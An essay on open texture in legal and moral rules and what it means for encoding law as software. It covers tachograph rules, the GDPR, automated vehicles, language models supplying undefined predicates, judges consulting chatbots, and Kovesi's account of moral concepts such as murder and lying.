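Defining the terms is the obvious way to prevent such trouble. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) examined a regulation that does this, EU Regulation 561/2006, which limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive. A tachograph, a recording device in the vehicle, supplies the data for checking compliance. Article 6(1) allows nine hours of daily driving time, which a driver may extend to ten hours no more than twice in a week. The regulation defines a week as running from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday, and daily driving time as the total driving time between one daily rest period and the next, or between a daily and a weekly rest period.

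A "daily" driving time can therefore begin on Sunday evening and end on Monday morning. If it lasts ten hours, it uses one of the two weekly extensions, but the regulation does not specify which week's. A programmer could count it in the week it starts or the week it ends. The table shows how each choice affects a driver who also has other extended shifts that fall wholly within one week.

| Other extensions in week 1 | Other extensions in week 2 | Counted where it starts | Counted where it ends |
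| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | breach | lawful |
| 1 | 2 | lawful | breach |
| 2 | 2 | breach | breach |

A third program could count the shift in whichever week helps the driver, which seems fair because the law is unclear. The driver's past compliance can then depend on what he does later. Suppose he has two other extensions in week 1 and one in week 2, and also drives extended shifts over the first and second Sunday nights. The first night's shift has to count in week 2, which is then full, so the second has to count in week 3. He can lawfully drive one more extension in week 3, but if he drives two, there is no lawful way to count the shifts. A police officer who checks his records on the Tuesday of week 3 cannot yet tell whether there will be a lawful way to count them.

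Guintchev and colleagues also write the article in Gallina, a formal language whose users can prove that a program meets its specification. In ordinary notation, for a list w of daily driving times:

WeeklyRecord(w) → (every time in w is at most 10) ∧ (at most two times in w are over 9)

This formula is precise, but it starts from a list that someone has already sorted into weeks. The decision about Sunday night therefore has to be part of the definition of WeeklyRecord(w), which the two lines of Gallina do not include. The formula also passes a driver whose record is too garbled to count as a week, because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Formal law would stop programmers from choosing different readings, but few drivers or police officers could read it, and the researchers do not claim that it would be better overall.

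They remark that terms such as "driving time" do not seem to have open texture, and for the Sunday shift they are right. Night driving was already familiar in 2006, and the tachograph records when the shift began and ended, so the shift is neither an unforeseen case nor a borderline one. The regulation is underspecified because it has two exact readings, and one more sentence, such as "a shift counts in the week in which it begins", would settle which applies. A rule can therefore be incomplete even if its terms have no open texture, and formalisation is a good way to find such gaps.

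"Driving" may still have open texture. The regulation defines driving time by what the equipment records as driving. If a lorry steers itself down the motorway while the driver sleeps in the cab, someone will have to decide whether he is driving or resting. The rule is meant to keep tired people from steering lorries, but that purpose doesn't clearly settle the question.

### "Safe" on the road

Open terms are a more urgent problem for automated vehicles. A program that advises a caseworker can pause while she interprets an open term, but a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 20 metres every second and has to act without waiting for a person to interpret it.

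Prakken studied this problem in Dutch traffic law in 2017 and found the same features that had troubled people encoding statutes since the 1980s, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, vagueness and open texture. For example, Dutch law forbids causing danger on the road but does not list what is dangerous. German law similarly requires everyone in traffic to be constantly cautious and considerate of one another.

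Encoders do best where "safe" has a physical meaning. German drivers must normally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. If both vehicles travel at speed v, the car behind reacts after t seconds and then brakes at rate b, and the car ahead brakes at rate f, the smallest safe gap is:

d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2f

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a fuller formula of this kind in 2017. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the reaction time is one second and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 45 metres if the car behind brakes at 4 m/s², and about 28 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s².

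The formula turns the question "Is this distance safe?" into questions about reaction times and brakes, which engineers can investigate. But somebody still has to choose how hard a braking manoeuvre to plan for. The car ahead might also hit a stationary lorry and stop far faster than it could by braking. A gap that allowed for this would be longer, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The encoder has to decide how much inconvenience to accept for how much safety, because the word "safe" in the law does not specify this.

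No comparable formula exists for caution or consideration. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, officials decide whether a vehicle is safe enough before it is on the road. A vehicle travels "safely" under the Act if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and ministers must write principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Deciding in advance solves the problem of speed, because the car doesn't have to wait for an official's judgment while driving. But officials must judge a type of vehicle without knowing the situations it will meet, and some of those situations will be untested.

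### What each way out costs

Encoders can also leave an open term out, and legislators can rewrite it. These choices can be compared using Article 33 of the GDPR. It requires an organisation that discovers a leak of personal data to notify the authorities "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

**One approach is to encode only the closed part of a rule.** For a data leak, the program starts a clock when someone reports the leak and sends a warning before 72 hours have passed. This is useful and easy to build, and nobody can seriously dispute the arithmetic. But a notification after 70 hours may still involve undue delay if the organisation knew everything on the first morning. A manager who sees a green light may think she has complied with the article, when the program has checked only one of its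 conditions. According to figures from Guitton and colleagues, only about a third of the GDPR's clauses have no open term, so a program that skipped every clause with one would omit most of the regulation.

An encoder can **replace the standard with a number**, for example by treating a leak as risky if it affects at least 100 people. The program can then answer every case, and two offices will get the same answer. However, it would report a leak of a hundred newsletter subscribers' email addresses but not a leak that revealed a woman's new address to her violent former husband. The number also doesn't show who chose it. A firm may have little alternative, because organisations have to plan for compliance while the law's meaning is uncertain, as *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) explains using the example of the EU's AI Act. The firm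 can still record that the threshold is its own guess.

**The program can pass the term to an official.** It prompts the organisation's data protection officer to decide whether the leak is likely to put anyone at risk. She can notice the violent husband. But the organisation has to pay for her time, can no longer guarantee uniform answers and must wait for her decision, which is awkward if the question is about delay. If most clauses need such a decision, the program becomes mainly a checklist, which may be worth having but saves less labour than its buyers probably expect.

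A legislature could **redraft the law**, for example to require a report of every leak within 72 hours. Supporters of rules as code often prefer redrafting because the text and the program would then match. It also has the best claim to legitimacy, since elected lawmakers make the choice. But a duty to report every leak would flood the authorities with reports of misdirected letters. Guitton and colleagues point out that lawmakers leave terms open partly to reach political agreement, and partly because they cannot list or even imagine all the situations they want to cover. A redraft that closes the term loses both benefits. Neither reason for openness applies to the Sunday shift, so redrafting is clearly the best remedy there.

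The right choice therefore depends on why the term is open. A gap like the one about the Sunday shift can be filled by writing a new sentence, while an evaluative term usually needs a person to judge whether it applies. Whichever of the four approaches is used, someone must also be responsible for revisiting the encoding when an unforeseen case arises.

### Three positions in 2026

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) supports the first approach. He thinks that "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" resist formalisation "because they are supposed to", and he wants to formalise only the law that can be formalised and ought to run as a program. He considers tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines tractable, but not constitutional interpretation.

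Data protection is a surprising entry because so many GDPR clauses contain open terms. Wiles could point to DAPRECO, a public encoding of GDPR provisions with 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define or classify things. But a large encoding can still contain predicates it does not define, so DAPRECO's size does not show that data protection law is closed.

Wiles's own example shows how hard it is to keep open terms out. He encodes a contract for Fluffy, an imaginary robot guard dog, which must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night and may use its taser. The contract contains none of the three excluded words, yet he concedes that "stop" could mean warn, block or tackle. The taser rule is more worrying. The code permits Fluffy to fire if a certain condition is true, but the contract states no such condition and the program does not define it. Somebody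 else must therefore decide when a machine may use force on a person, the most important judgement in the contract, and supply the answer as an input.

Wiles also tested whether GPT-4 could do the encoding. In January 2024 he gave it four English norms, and three of the translations ran without error messages but were wrong. One norm was that if a manager has a duty to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. The model's program never checked whether the person was a manager, so it applied the rule to anybody's secretary. Wiles noticed the three mistakes only when he was preparing the paper. Four examples from one old model are weak evidence of how often current models fail, but they show that a person can read a faulty encoding and approve it.

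Heydari and Leowald propose training a language model to translate provisions into a formal language, using scores from a small, separate program called the kernel, which checks each translation. A translation earns nothing if it is badly formed, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the checks, and full credit if it also passes a set of tests taken from legal commentary and worked examples. They argue that open texture still leaves enough to verify, namely the results of closed provisions and the steps of the argument for open-ended legal tests.

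Their example of an open-ended test is the American test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because it substantially affects interstate commerce. The model must mark each of the test's five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason, which allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations of marks. The kernel rejects any combination that marks the second factor as supporting, because the analysis should then have ended at an earlier stage. The remaining 162 still allow all three answers on whether the activity is "economic in nature". Checking for missing factors is useful because lawyers do forget them, but it rewards the model for a complete argument, and the model can learn to write complete arguments for either side.

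The score for closed provisions also depends on the tests. Suppose the commentary on "without undue delay" contains two examples, one in which ten days was acceptable and one in which ninety was not. A translation that sets the limit at 30 days passes both tests and earns full credit, and so does one that sets it at 60, although neither number is in the law. Heydari and Leowald admit that the kernel would verify a wrong rule, and propose to reduce this risk with many automatically generated tests and with expert review. More tests help with a tax formula, because somebody can work out the right answers, but for an open term the answers those tests would need are missing.

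Heydari and Leowald reply that courts keep supplying answers. For example, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may regulate marijuana that people grow for their own medical use, so that question is now closed. But in a case they cite in a footnote, a court of appeals treated it as settled by precedent that a dredge, a floating platform for digging up the seabed, was not a "vessel", and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that it was. A model trained on the earlier decisions would have been rewarded for an answer the Supreme Court later rejected. Heydari and Leowald have not yet built their system and tested it against others, so how often this would matter is unknown.

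COHUBICOL's researchers object that encoding a law fixes its interpretation too early, a problem that better verification would not solve. Mireille Hildebrandt, who led the project, argued in 2020 that law in the form of code freezes the future. People can argue about what a written rule means until a court decides the case at hand, but code needs one meaning before it can run. A programmer therefore settles the interpretation before the people it affects can contest it, and the program applies it to all of them at once.

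If the enforcement software counts the lorry driver's Sunday shift in the week it started, he receives a fine based on one of two defensible readings, and he may not know about the other. Guintchev and colleagues add that he would have to work through large amounts of recorded data to prove his point, and that he often cannot inspect the program. In Spain, a foundation had to go to court to seek the source code of the software that decides who gets a discount on electricity.

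Defenders of rules as code can answer that officials have always chosen a reading before anyone could object, as the Home Office did with "good character". A published encoding could make the choice easier to find, because a lawyer could search it for the line about Sunday shifts. This answer is fair where the government publishes the code and explains the choice, as French authorities have had to do with some of their software. Otherwise COHUBICOL's criticism still applies, most strongly when an encoder has replaced an open term with a number. The driver can ask a caseworker to consider an argument that her guidance does not mention, but the software will count his shift as before until someone with the authority to change it agrees to listen to him.

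## Can a language model decide the open predicates?

A large language model can supply the value of an undefined predicate such as Vehicle(x) in place of a clerk or a warden. The formal rule stays as written. The program sends the model a description of the object with the question "Is this a vehicle?" and uses the "yes" or "no" it returns as a premise in the deduction.

### A statute with a model at its leaves

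Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested such a hybrid on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. In simplified form, the first variant of the offence is:

Offence(x) ↔ (IncitesHatred(x) ∨ CallsForViolence(x)) ∧ ThreatensPeace(x) ∧ (TargetsGroup(x) ∨ TargetsSection(x) ∨ TargetsIndividual(x))

Here x is a social media post. ThreatensPeace(x) means that the post is suited to disturbing the public peace, and the last three predicates cover the people whom the statute protects. The system works in four steps:

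1. A lawyer draws the statute as a tree. Its branches are "and" and "or", and its leaves are the undefined predicates.
2. For each leaf, she writes a short summary of the definitions and leading decisions that bear on it.
3. For each leaf, the program gives a language model the post and that leaf's summary, and accepts only "yes" or "no".
4. The program combines the answers by ordinary logic.

One post in the test collection calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and a degenerate race that deserves to be wiped out. Von Cossel thinks the post calls for violence and targets a protected group, but is not suited to disturbing the peace because the majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion. The formula is false if that condition fails, so the post is not an offence under this provision.

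He compared the hybrid with a plain prompt that gave the same models the statute, the definitions and the logical structure in words, and let them reach a verdict. Precision is the share of flagged posts that human annotators judged illegal, and recall is the share of illegal posts that the system flagged.

| Model | Precision with tree | Recall with tree | Precision with prompt | Recall with prompt |
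| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

With the prompt alone, the models flagged mostly lawful posts. For instance, many models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers. The tree reduced such errors because a post, however repellent, had to satisfy every element of this offence.

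The choice of model still mattered with the tree. Given the same formula and the same summaries, Mistral Large caught 89% of the illegal posts and GPT-5 mini caught 14%. A platform that switched models would in effect be applying a different law, without anyone editing a rule. Because the formula joins required elements with "and", a model that misses one element misses the offence. If a model recognises each of three required elements 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the program finds only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the offences.

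The figures also provide little evidence about disputed cases, because von Cossel left out the 132 posts, of 1,000, on which two lay annotators disagreed. In a smaller set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o with the tree identified eight of the nine illegal posts but also flagged five lawful ones. Von Cossel works for the Rulemapping Group as well as for a research institute, so an independent test would be welcome.

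### Giving the model precedents

A model might do better on disputed predicates if it could consult past decisions. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, tried this with a rule of Dutch insolvency law that lets the person winding up a bankrupt's affairs cancel earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. For example, the rule could apply when a director sells himself the company car shortly before the bankruptcy and offsets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company.

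The system applied a rule written in Catala and left three questions to a language model: whether the debtor acted voluntarily, whether the transaction harmed the creditors, and whether the parties knew or ought to have known that it would harm them. For each question, the system searched 846 Dutch judgments for similar cases and gave the model the relevant passages.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 each led to the right verdict in six or seven of ten cases outside that collection. Supplying five or ten precedents instead of none hardly changed the score. Ten cases are too few to reveal a modest benefit, and most came from a journal that publishes legally interesting decisions, so they were probably harder than average. The models did cite decisions to support their conclusions, so the precedents gave readers something to check.

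One of these cases concerned a payment that the debtor had passed on to a third party. Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same precedent but reached opposite conclusions. Gemini applied it by analogy and found that the creditors had lost money they could have claimed. GPT-5.5 distinguished it because the payment only corrected a bank's mistake, and the court had taken the same view. Boven and colleagues regard both positions as defensible. The search had found a relevant precedent, but the precedent left the question open, as we would expect from the reason model when a new case contains a new factor.

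Linna and Linna give a general reason to expect this with clauses about what is "reasonable" or "fair". They argue that better retrieval cannot settle such clauses, because no reference material covers them in every context, and that splitting the task among several models does not help, because the terms do not break down into well-defined factors. This is too pessimistic about "reasonable" in familiar settings, where courts have decided hundreds of similar disputes, but it is right about settings where nobody has ruled, because even a perfect search would find no answer.

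The formal part of the Dutch system worked well. In another case, Mistral's explanation placed a 2005 transaction within one year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The program compared the dates and did not apply the one-year presumption. But the mistaken explanation stayed in the output, so a reader who looked only at the prose would have misunderstood why the program decided as it did.

### Judges who consulted a chatbot

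Some American judges have asked a language model about open terms without building any formal rule around it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024), a landscaper whose insurance policy covered "landscaping" had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden. His insurer refused to defend him when someone sued over it. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and described this in a separate opinion.

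The chatbots suggested that the installation was landscaping, but the court ruled against the landscaper (Carrier Management, 2024). The ruling is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it seems because, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, he lost because he had denied in his insurance application that he built recreational or playground equipment.

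Newsom argued that models are worth consulting because their training data range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so they should reflect how ordinary people use words. In a passage quoted in AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, he suggested only that models might provide "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and the other usual tools.

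Newsom returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching them, and federal guidelines increase the sentence if a victim was "physically restrained". Newsom asked the models the same question several times to see how much the answers varied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024). The answers could not affect the case because, as the Eleventh Circuit (2024) explained, its earlier decisions controlled the outcome.

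In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals reviewed the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a parked car. Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F (about 37°C) with the windows down a few inches, as LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports. ChatGPT answered with an unequivocal yes. According to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025), Deahl also noted that ChatGPT could distinguish this danger from the danger of leaving a dog outside on a cold day.

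Whether a hot car harms a dog is a question of fact that someone could answer by measuring the temperature and asking a vet. "Is a trampoline landscaping?" remains open even when everyone knows what the man built. In dissent, Deahl used ChatGPT's answer about the dog to support his claim that the danger was common knowledge. The majority reversed the conviction because the prosecution had to prove the crime with evidence, "not with appeals to common knowledge", a requirement that even a correct answer from ChatGPT would not have met.

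### Nine ways to ask one question

Newsom's argument from training data can be tested. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 138 short stories about insurance claims to GPT-4 and to 14 models with publicly available parameters, the largest with 70 billion. More than 1,300 native English speakers had already judged whether the policy in each story covered the loss, with about 30 answers per story.

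They asked each question in nine ways without changing the facts. One version was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether John was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order. The results were:

- **Consistency:** There were 2,070 combinations of a model and a story. In all but nine, the model's verdict depended on the wording.
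- **Size of the shift:** The researchers asked Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat version whether it agreed that the person was covered, and then whether it agreed that he was not. The share of stories in which it found coverage shifted by 46 percentage points.
- **Match with people:** The best result was GPT-4's on the plain yes-or-no question, where R² was 0.60. This means that the model's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between stories in how many people found coverage. The Llama chat model reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

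The first result exaggerates the problem for a judge. Three of the smaller models gave the same verdict on all 138 stories when asked the plain question, and nobody would rely on those. Some wordings also contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 stories, or about half. But even after the researchers removed the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items. A lawyer could try different wordings until one favoured her client.

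Purushothama and colleagues looked at the human answers when choosing the cutoff for turning GPT-4's probabilities into verdicts. With that cutoff, GPT-4 matched the majority of people in 83% of the stories, whereas always answering "covered" would have matched in 61%. In one story where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority, a woman's policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water". She had filled a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracked. Only 17% of people favoured coverage, presumably because paint is not water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured it.

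GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other models from 2024 or earlier. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and others have since tested GPT-5, released in 2025. With its reasoning mode on, its answers were fairly stable when the wording changed, but they still did not correlate well with people's. No test of this kind seems to have been published for models released in 2026. The instability may therefore be largely a problem of older models, but evidence that newer ones follow ordinary usage is still missing.

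### The case for using models

Defenders of models compare them with what judges use now. A judge can choose among dictionaries until one suits her, and her own sense of a word reflects only one speaker's usage. A model could limit that discretion, and it costs almost nothing to consult. It also only has to do better than the alternatives, and Tobia's experiments showed how often dictionaries and usage data mislead people. Purushothama and colleagues report a study by Martínez, based on terms that American courts had actually interpreted, in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of items. Martínez concluded that models can match the lay consensus at least as often as the court did.

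*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) adds that people disagree with one another much more than models do. Using data from Jonathan Choi, a critic of the models, it also finds that GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, compared with 21 to 23 for a typical person.

That makes asking a model roughly as informative as asking one stranger, which is respectable, since a judge may be less typical than a stranger. But the average of 30 randomly chosen people would usually fall within about four points of the true average, because their individual differences largely cancel out. An appeal court could afford such a survey for one disputed word, but it would cost too much to run one for each of the thousands of objects an automatic gate classifies, so cost is a stronger reason to use a model for the gate.

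Models can also reproduce some surprising features of human judgement. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When judging whether someone had been negligent, the models, like the human participants, gave more weight to what others normally do than to costs and benefits, which is contrary to legal textbooks. Arbel suggests that, with proper limits, such a tool may become a dictionary for judgements of reasonableness.

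### One answer where people differ

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, raise an objection that would remain even if models were more accurate. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate readings and a model returns just one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about its meaning. They count vagueness as a form of ambiguity.

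Asking a chatbot whether installing a trampoline is landscaping assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first. "Landscaping" could mean improving how land looks, maintaining its plants, or altering the grounds in general. A user who gets only a "yes" does not see the other meanings or the value judgement in choosing among them.

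Judges also choose a single reading, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a judge has to give reasons, under her own name, that the losing side can appeal against. A model has no such duty, people tend to treat its confident prose as final, and it can apply one reading to an enormous number of cases. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is an obvious borderline case. A "yes" or "no" from the model hides both that the case is borderline and that somebody needs to decide what the law should do about such books.

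On this view, agreement between models can hide reasonable disagreement between people, and users may conclude that there was never anything to dispute. The defenders' evidence that models disagree less than people supports the claim that models are predictable, but it may also mean that the models leave out some human opinions.

Von Cossel's hybrid has this problem by design, because it accepts only "yes" or "no" at each leaf. An encoder could allow a third answer, "arguable", and evaluating the formula would show whether the doubt affects the result. In the post about potatoes, ThreatensPeace(x) is false, so nobody needs to decide whether Germans are a "section of the population" in Germany. The program would refer a post to a person only if an arguable leaf could change the result. This would also avoid Gordon's complaint about Gardner's program, that it might raise questions irrelevant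 to the outcome.

The repair works only if the model returns "arguable" when it should. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a hybrid that has the model extract the facts twice and declines to answer if the two versions differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention a content-moderation system that judges a post under several rewritten versions of its policy and sends the post to the policy's writers if the verdicts conflict. Both methods catch unstable answers but miss contested questions that the model always answers the same way, as Claude 3.5 did with most of the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected.

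### Predicting an answer and settling it

A model may predict what most people or most courts would say about an object. Researchers can measure the accuracy of these predictions, and later models may be very accurate. Whether a model's answer settles the matter depends on who has the authority to decide, which an accuracy score cannot establish.

Even if a model could predict every survey perfectly, the council would still have to choose a cutoff, as it would with a real survey, and decide whether popular usage is the right test. The judges who classified the towed poultry shed as a vehicle relied on the purpose of the tyre rule rather than the dictionary definition. People who judge care by common practice might well have excused the tug owners whom Learned Hand held liable in *The T.J. Hooper*, and a perfect simulation of those people would have produced the same verdict.

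A lawyer can use a model's prediction of what a court would hold to advise a client, but a judge can't rely on it in the same way when no court has ruled on the question. If she has to decide whether a powered exoskeleton is a vehicle and asks a model what a court would hold, the model is predicting her own decision. Once she adopts the answer, the prediction is correct because she adopted it, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model understood the law. A later model that learns from her judgment will then be trained on the earlier model's guess as if it were precedent.

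The distinction suggests that a hybrid is most useful for the many cases that are settled in substance but described in untidy prose, such as a letter that describes an ordinary car without using the word. Entering Vehicle(c) from the letter decides nothing new, and a model can save a clerk a great deal of work by doing it. The 868 posts on which both annotators agreed were mostly cases of this kind, so the hybrid's good results on them are evidence for this use.

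A council could also give a model authority by enacting that a thing is a vehicle if a named version of the model answers "yes" to a fixed question about it. This would close the term by decision, just as tying it to the licensing register would. Drivers could ask the model the same question before setting out, which would partly meet Holmes's demand for fair warning. But the council would have to choose the model, the version and the wording, and any of these choices could reverse the result for a borderline object. Linna and Linna argue that if a decision relies on a model, the parties must be able to challenge the prompt and the choice of model, much as they would challenge an expert's choice of instrument.

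Such a by-law would also settle the exoskeleton question without anyone considering whether a quiet park matters more than letting a disabled woman walk in it. The council could avoid this by using the model's answer to control the gate but letting her call a warden, whose ruling would replace the model's.

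## Are moral concepts open-textured in the same way?

The warden's ruling on the exoskeleton counts because the council gave her the power to make it. People also follow norms that no council made, such as those against murder and lying, and some researchers want machines to follow them too.

Philosophers had already extended the idea of open texture from law to ethics. Julius Kovesi used it in *Moral Notions*, published in 1967 and reissued as Kovesi (2004), and Brennan (1977) devoted a book to the subject, *Open-texture of Moral Concepts*. A doctoral dissertation, *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982), traces the idea from Waismann through Hart to Kovesi and describes open-textured terms as "permanently potentially vague".

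### The reason for having a notion

Kovesi begins with the example of a table, which may be round or square, made of wood or iron, with three legs or four. He calls these variable features the material elements of a table. The formal element is whatever explains why we call all these objects "tables" but not others. For tables, it is roughly that people who sit on chairs need a flat surface at a convenient height. *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy*, from the AAPAE, an Australian association for applied ethics, suggests that a better name for the formal element would be "the reason why we have the concept".

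Murder has the same structure. One person drives a knife into his victim, another uses poison, and a third pushes someone over a cliff. An encoder who worked from such examples might write:

Murder(x, y) ↔ Stabs(x, y) ∨ Poisons(x, y) ∨ PushesOffCliff(x, y)

This definition would count a woman who stabs an attacker in self-defence as a murderer, and miss anyone who uses a new method. Kovesi points out that a killer could not defend himself by showing that his method resembled no recorded murder. He would have to show that he did not intend the death, for example, or that he had a legal right to kill. According to Kovesi, acts of murder belong together because in each of them someone intentionally takes the life of an innocent person for personal gain or satisfaction:

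Murder(x, y) ↔ Kills(x, y) ∧ Intends(x, y) ∧ Innocent(y) ∧ ForGain(x, y)

The second formula covers methods that nobody has invented yet. But it leaves out a fanatic who kills a stranger for a cause and gets nothing from it, unless serving the cause counts as satisfaction. It also contains the word "innocent", a moral word that needs its own definition. These problems fit Kovesi's view that a formal element is difficult to state precisely once and for all, and that it can change as people's needs change.

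Kovesi goes further than Wittgenstein, who explained "game" by overlapping similarities. He thinks that similarities alone could connect anything to anything. Bombarding a city with cannon uses balls, as football does, and a duel needs two people, as chess does, but neither is a game. His own example is the inadvertent act. A man knocks over a teapot while reaching for the salt, and on another day he jumps back from a wave and crushes a sandcastle. The two events do not look alike, but we group them because we need to excuse people for the unintended by-products of what they do.

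Kovesi uses "open texture" differently from Waismann. He says that "table" has an open texture because even unmistakable tables can be made in many ways, and he distinguishes this from the way one colour shades into another. A new poison shows the open texture of "murder" in Kovesi's sense but not in Waismann's, because everyone can see that the poisoner committed murder. Kovesi uses the term to warn against defining moral predicates by what a camera could record. Waismann's kind of doubt arises when people understand why they have a notion but still cannot tell whether a new case falls under it.

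*Kovesi's Moral Point of View* raises a further difficulty. Kovesi holds that we form each concept from a point of view, which determines what falls under it, but he declines to explain what the moral point of view is. He does offer a test of whether someone has grasped a moral notion, which is whether she can recognise a new act, quite unlike the old ones, as another instance. Parents can use this test on a child, but it doesn't supply criteria that someone could encode as a formal rule.

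### Watertight terms

Kovesi nevertheless thinks people can close some moral terms completely. He treats a lie as saying something false with intent to deceive. A woman who tells a maniac that her brother is out, when he is hiding upstairs, has therefore lied, and she was right to. Kovesi invents the word "savingdeceit" for such acts. If people stopped calling them lies, they could say that lying is always wrong.

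Nobody would behave any better as a result. Kovesi insists that "lying is always wrong" would then report a fact about how we had built the word "lying". He thinks "prejudice" already works like this. We can say "this is a lie, but go ahead", but not "this is prejudice, but go ahead", because anyone with good grounds for treating two people differently will deny that she is prejudiced. In a program, the two kinds of term would look like this:

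1. Lie(x) ∧ ¬SavingDeceit(x) → Wrong(x)
2. Prejudice(x) → Wrong(x)

The rule about prejudice needs no exceptions only because any argument about exceptions becomes an argument about what counts as prejudice. An encoder who finds a moral rule without exceptions should check whether its predicate already includes the moral judgment.

Kovesi argues against Waismann that moral terms such as "prejudice" can be watertight. A definition cannot list every fact that might matter, but he thinks it doesn't have to, because relevant facts come in a limited number of types and a definition can deal with a whole type at once. The definition of "prejudice" rules out every possible reason for treating people differently, because the word applies only to people who make up their minds on grounds other than reasons. The argument works as long as each new case brings facts of a type that somebody has already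 thought of.

### Lying, case by case

Kovesi's account of a lie gives an encoder a short definition, where x is an act:

Lie(x) ↔ SaysFalse(x) ∧ MeansToDeceive(x)

The table shows how the definition applies to six cases. It also shows whether the speaker believed the statement was false, because many philosophers would put that belief in the definition instead of actual falsehood.

| Case | Statement is false | Speaker believes it false | Speaker means to deceive |
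| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A seller says that his car has never crashed, though he crashed it himself | yes | yes | yes |
| Asked about crashes, he says truthfully that he has never made an insurance claim | no | no | yes |
| A prisoner tries to mislead soldiers about a fugitive, but by chance names the right hiding place | no | yes | yes |
| A poker player raises on a weak hand | no statement about the cards | – | yes |
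| A poker player with a weak hand says "I have a flush" | yes | yes | yes |
| A dealer publishes a false advert that nobody has read | yes | no | no |

The seller's false statement is a lie on any account. His remark about insurance is not a lie under the formula, although he says it to make the buyer believe there was no crash. People have long argued about whether misleading someone with the truth is any better than lying. The prisoner, who comes from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, is a borderline case too. He did everything a liar does, and his statement was true only because he was wrong about where the fugitive was. An encoder who knows about these cases can settle them by adding Misleads(x), or by requiring that the speaker disbelieve the statement instead of that it be false.

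The player who raises has made no claim about his cards, so he has not lied. The player who announces a flush he doesn't have meets both conditions for lying, yet in a game that allows such talk hardly anyone would blame him. Kovesi would ask why we have the concept of lying at all. One plausible reason is that we depend on one another's word, which poker players have agreed not to do during the game. We could say that the player did not really lie, or that he told a permitted lie. The choice makes little practical difference, because he did nothing wrong either way.

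Suppose a car dealer uses a program that writes thousands of versions of an advert, shows them to different customers, and keeps the version that sells the most cars. The winning version says that a car has had one previous owner, when it has had four. The dealer never reads it. Nobody thought the sentence was false or meant customers to believe it, but the program kept it because they did believe it. The dealer was careless and may owe them compensation, but it is less clear whether he, or anyone, lied to them.

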